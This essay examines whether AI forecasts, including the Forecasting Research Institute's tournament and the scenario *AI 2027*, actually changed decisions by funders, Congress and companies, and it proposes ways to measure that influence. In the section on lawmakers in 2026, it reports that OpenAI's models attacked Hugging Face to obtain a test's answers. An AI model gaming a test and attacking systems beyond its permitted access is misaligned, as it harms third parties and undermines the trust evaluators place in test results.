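In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of this kind. It wanted tasks that mattered and closely resembled real work, with the hardest taking a human expert at least a few hours. Scores were to rise gradually instead of jumping from failure to success. By July 2024 it had awarded $25 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that the tournament partly inspired the call and that the institute was told it had played a role. The published call supports this, because it cites the tournament in explaining why existing tests were inadequate.

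This counts as a changed decision, but it is hard to say how much the tournament contributed. The call mentions it in footnotes, alongside many other criticisms of existing tests, and the rapid progress of models such as GPT-4 had already made better tests an obvious thing to fund. Open Philanthropy might well have issued a similar call anyway. The call also does not show that Open Philanthropy accepted the tournament's risk forecasts. Open Philanthropy used the pattern of agreement and disagreement among forecasters, which would have been just as informative if every probability had been wrong.

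The call also excluded projects that collected expert forecasts, and listed the tournament as an example. In a companion call, Coefficient Giving invited such projects, cited the tournament as a model, and said it was especially interested in conditional forecasts. Some money from the benchmarks call still went to forecasting, through a $532,400 grant from Open Philanthropy to Metaculus for tournaments comparing language models with human forecasters. The grant probably helped pay for the contests between bots and professionals described earlier.

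The tournament's record on AI appears poor. Longterm Wiki reports that, for the AI advances that later happened, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. This measure can mislead because it leaves out the advances that didn't happen. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 20 events, two of which occur, is perfectly calibrated, yet the average for those two is only 10%. But the other evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI makes a real bias likely here too. The institute's chief executive accepts this and admits to being underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities.

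### Who read *AI 2027*?

Few forecasts about AI have had as many readers as *AI 2027*. In its round-up of reactions, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the website within weeks. The team also gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

The best evidence that the scenario *AI 2027* reached the top of government comes from Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the journalist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later Douthat released an interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Vance said he had skipped the Kokotajlo episode but had "read the paper of the guy that you had on". He did not name the paper, but *AI 2027* is by far the most likely candidate. In their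 introduction to a later podcast about Kokotajlo's work, Rodriguez and Cox also say that Vance read it.

Vance does not seem to have adopted the scenario's view of the economy after reading it. He told Douthat that he expected AI to make people such as truck drivers more productive, much as cash machines had changed the work of bank tellers, and agreed that this implied a fairly slow pace of change. He was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots and about no bank account being secure.

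Douthat then asked whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Some people who wanted a slowdown thought the scenario had failed, since the vice president had immediately returned to the race with China. Others were encouraged that he had not dismissed a pause outright. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how he would have answered before he read the paper, and there seems to be no record of that. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him telling a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But that speech was about regulation in general, and if asked about a pause that day, he could have given the same answer he gave Douthat.

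A House hearing a month after the interview shows how hard it is to trace a scenario's influence once its ideas are circulating. Representative Moran asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and write their own rules, and a witness replied that the danger begins when an AI can build its successors (U.S. Congress, 2025). This idea is central to *AI 2027*, but neither speaker mentioned the scenario in that exchange, and researchers had discussed the idea for decades. Moran or the witness may have encountered it in the scenario, in other writing, or through someone who had read about it.

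The forecast that members did hear at length came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He told them that extremely powerful systems would arrive within "18 months or so", and that truly transformative technology would come by the end of 2026. He used this to argue for a federal law, and for leaving states free to act if Congress didn't pass one. Representative Moulton, who had just argued against stopping states from regulating, hoped that Clark's answer would influence his colleagues' votes that week. Moulton was using the forecast in an ongoing debate, but he already agreed with Clark's conclusion.

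The forecast was also impossible to score, because Clark did not define "transformative" and at other points in the hearing spoke of "single-digit years" and of several years. AI solved a Millennium Problem before his deadline, which some people would count as transformative and others wouldn't. His testimony could support planning for 18 months or for nine years, and officials would make different choices in each case. His company also sells AI and wanted more power stations and tighter export controls on chips, so he had reasons to stress how little time was left.

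The success of *AI 2027* seems to have led to one small decision. According to a blog archive headed *AI Futures Project*, a grant programme was "encouraged by the reception" of the scenario in the United States and gave $30,000 to a team that produces similar scenarios and explains them to European Union policymakers. The funders were responding to the scenario's popularity, which doesn't show whether its forecasts were right. Its writers have since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Any influence this scenario has should be easier to trace, because it openly recommends a policy and a government that adopted it would have to negotiate that deal.

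### What moved lawmakers in 2026

Forecasts do not appear to have driven American policy, since press accounts link officials' growing concern about AI to other causes. Platformer reported that the Trump administration was reconsidering its view of AI risk because of a new frontier model. Semafor reported that members of both parties proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI after OpenAI's models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also linked Congress's attention to cyberattacks carried out by AI.

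Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a researcher leaving Anthropic had jolted some lawmakers by writing that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This warning is a kind of forecast, but it gave no probability, and it carried weight because of who wrote it. The first results of the Automated AI Risk Outlook, dated the same day as Gold's article, gave a more careful estimate, a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. Lawmakers who wanted to act had little reason to quote that figure, which is also much harder to use in a speech than "could kill everyone".

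On 3 September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The following week, according to Common Dreams, Sanders cited AI researchers' warnings as the reason for the bill, and his co-sponsor, Representative Casar, said those warnings should wake up Congress. But the bill seems to have come before that week's warnings, so at most they won it support. Sanders may have relied on earlier warnings or forecasts, which he could confirm by naming them.

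At least one forecaster was invited to brief senators. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced an hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Ajeya Cotra, whose repeated underestimates of AI progress were discussed earlier, was due to be one of the three speakers. She may have been invited for reasons other than her forecasts, since IAPP noted that she had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

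The proposals themselves do not appear to rest on any particular forecast. Axios described a 269-page bipartisan draft from House members, released in June 2026, days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. The draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years, give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, and require the largest developers to write plans for dealing with risks before they release new models. Lawmakers don't need a probability to justify such rules, but the rules contain unstated forecasts. Blocking state laws for three years involves a guess about how much AI will change in that time, and by Clark's timetable, the country would have transformative AI for most of that period.

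There is no public sign that a forecast shaped the September 2026 voluntary agreement between the White House and AI companies either. Britain's clearest official attempt to look ahead, *AI Scenarios 2030*, deliberately leaves out probabilities.

The European Union has gone further than either country by asking companies that sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to estimate when their models will pass the highest level of risk those models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and companies may draw on forecasts and surveys to make it. This gives companies a regular reason to make forecasts, which intelligence analysts never got from the American platforms, but it does not show that a forecast influenced the code. If regulators keep the estimates, they will be able to score each company's record within a few years.

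### Was it worth $100 million?

The argument over money began on effective altruism's main discussion forum in spring 2026. The critic who started it had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year, had made money betting on Polymarket, and had benefited from the status that forecasting brings. The critic argued that donors in the movement had put nearly $100 million into forecasting and had almost nothing to show for it, while other causes could point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria. The critic also compared forecasting to blockchain, saying that enthusiasts loved the tool but were still looking for a problem it solved.

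The $100 million is a rough estimate, and after publishing it the critic was still considering a proper count of the grants. At least one item was wrong. The critic listed the Swift Centre among organisations that had received millions, and the centre replied that it hadn't. But the total is plausible. The Maryland and RAND platforms received about $11.4 million between them, Open Philanthropy lists a $5.5 million grant to Metaculus for its platform, and another participant in the debate put the Forecasting Fund's grants for 2025 alone at $15.9 million. These total about $33 million, excluding the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier grants, Manifold and many smaller projects.

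The institute's chief executive replied that forecasting research is a public good, like the statistics website Our World in Data or the work of a think tank. It helps many people a little, and its impact is hard to measure. Governments and donors will spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so it seems sensible to spend a small fraction of that on learning whose predictions deserve trust. The chief executive was also frank about the field's failings, and said its impact had been "far from the dream" they had long had for it.

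This defence is reasonable, but it would protect almost any research from criticism, since most research has some diffuse benefits. The critic therefore asked for an estimate of what a changed decision was worth and how much the institute had contributed to it. In symbols, a forecast's benefit is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *B*

where *p*₀ is the chance of a good decision without the forecast, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *B* is how much better that decision is than the alternative. Suppose a safeguard would bring benefits worth $50 million, and a forecast raises the chance that a company adopts it from 40% to 45%. The forecast is then worth $2.5 million, and a study that cost $1 million was a good buy. If the forecast raises the chance by only one point, it is worth $500,000 and the study was a waste. (These figures are invented.) The forecasters would have to tell a rise of five points from a rise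 of one, and people who have just advised a company are badly placed to do that. The critic also distrusted any case built on a small probability multiplied by a huge benefit.

Others thought the critic was giving up too soon, and one grant-maker said too little time had passed to judge. That is fair for the institute, which was a little over three years old, and for AI forecasters, which had only just become accurate. It is less convincing for crowd forecasting platforms, since the American intelligence agencies had one for a decade and let it close.

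The critic also argued that useful inventions spread without help, as chatbots did, and that a product that needs constant promotion probably isn't useful. Another participant pointed to seatbelts and vaccines, which saved lives but needed years of campaigning. The American cities described earlier support the second view, because they adopted proven improvements to their letters about as rarely as unproven ones. Slow uptake is therefore weak evidence about whether a tool works. The cities' record also suggests that paying for more accuracy won't increase uptake. Several people on both sides agreed that funders had spent too much on platforms and too little on getting forecasts used in decisions.

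Past waste is also a poor guide to the next grant. A donor should still give another $10 million if it would produce $20 million in benefits, even if the first $100 million produced only $10 million. The real disagreement is whether any such opportunity exists, and neither side had evidence that could settle it.

Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, which in effect changes the standard for funding forecasting projects, because they will presumably now compete with other work on AI, such as safety research. One participant had argued for this comparison, noting that the institute's defence would have little substance without its points about AI.

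### Could the forecasts have done harm?

A few people in the debate thought that the institute's influence, if real, might be bad. They made three separate arguments.

One objection was that the scaling policies are weak and that companies ignore them when profits are at stake, so it is no achievement for forecasts to inform them. The objection has some merit, since a company can rewrite its own rules, and participants said that Anthropic and OpenAI had already retreated from some of theirs. But if the policies don't affect what companies do, then a forecast that shaped the policies did no harm through them either.

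Another argument was that a company consulting superforecasters may relax if they think AI will almost certainly not cause extinction. The person making this argument gave the superforecasters' figure in the 2022 tournament as 1%, but that was their median for extinction from any cause by 2100, and their figure for AI alone was lower. In a world of 8 billion people, even a 0.4% chance of human extinction amounts to 32 million expected deaths, and the expert figure of 3% amounts to 240 million. Even the lower figure would justify very expensive precautions, so the danger comes from readers who treat 0.4% as zero. The institute's chief executive added that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts have disagreed less, as in the institute's 2025 study of biological risk. That advice is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell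 whether it made any company more or less careful.

The last argument was that helping AI companies avoid small accidents could be a mistake, because small accidents lead governments to regulate before a large one happens. Lawmakers do respond to incidents, as they did with the kill-switch bill after the Hugging Face attack. But the person who made the argument was only about 51% sure of it, and judging it would require weighing the harm from the accidents against the value of laws that might not pass or might not work. An opponent replied that companies need accurate information about their models, citing the British AI Security Institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos model, which confirmed that it was very good at hacking. The opponent said that, from the outside, this confirmation seemed critical to Anthropic's decision to hold back a public release. If that is right, a test of what a model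 could already do affected a decision more visibly than any known forecast has.

### How to find out whether a forecast mattered

It is hard to tell whether a forecast changed a decision about AI, because such decisions have many causes. In September 2026, a senator might have read about a hacking incident, a researcher's resignation and a new OpenAI model within a couple of weeks, and might also have seen a forecast. Asking the senator afterwards which of these mattered won't help much, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds. If a forecast persuades a department not to act, there is no announcement to trace. Officials also often invite advice from forecasters they already agree with, so a decision that matches a forecast is weak evidence that the forecast influenced it.

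An easy improvement would be for each official to record their own probability and the option they favour before opening a forecast, and again afterwards. Researchers could then see whether beliefs and recommendations moved towards the forecast. They would still need a comparison group, because officials might have changed their minds anyway after another week of thinking.

A randomised trial could test whether forecasts change decisions. Coefficient Giving would be a good place to start, because it makes many similar decisions and its grant-makers already predict the outcomes of their grants. It could randomly assign upcoming grants to three groups. Staff would decide on the first group as usual. For the second, they would receive a briefing with the forecasters' reasons but no probability, and for the third, the same briefing with the probability included. Comparing the second and third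 groups would isolate the effect of the probability, which the Czech project could not do.

Such a trial must be fairly large. Suppose staff change 10% of their recommendations after the briefing without a probability and 25% after the briefing with one. Researchers would need about 100 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the true figures were 10% and 15%, they would need nearly 700 in each group. A ministry's AI team may not make 700 comparable decisions in a decade, so several departments would have to take part. Staff would also have to avoid sharing forecasts with colleagues whose cases are in another group. One researcher in the forum debate, who is connected with a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, knew of no completed trial of this kind but was working on one.

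Investigators can't run a randomised trial on a single large decision such as a White House accord, so they have to work more like historians, using emails, drafts and dates. To have influenced the decision, a forecast must have reached the decision-maker beforehand. The case is stronger if an earlier draft recommended something else, the new draft repeats the forecast's wording or figures, and no other news arrived in between. The same method can rule out causes, as the dates did for some of the warnings that Sanders cited.

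This might also work for the confidential cases if the Forecasting Research Institute and its clients let an outside reviewer, with a security clearance where necessary, compare the drafts from before and after the forecasts arrived. The reviewer would publish only the totals, for instance that clients could show a changed recommendation in four of 20 cases and a changed decision in one. The institute should choose the 20 cases before anyone knows how they turned out, or list every case it has worked on. Otherwise it could submit only its successes.
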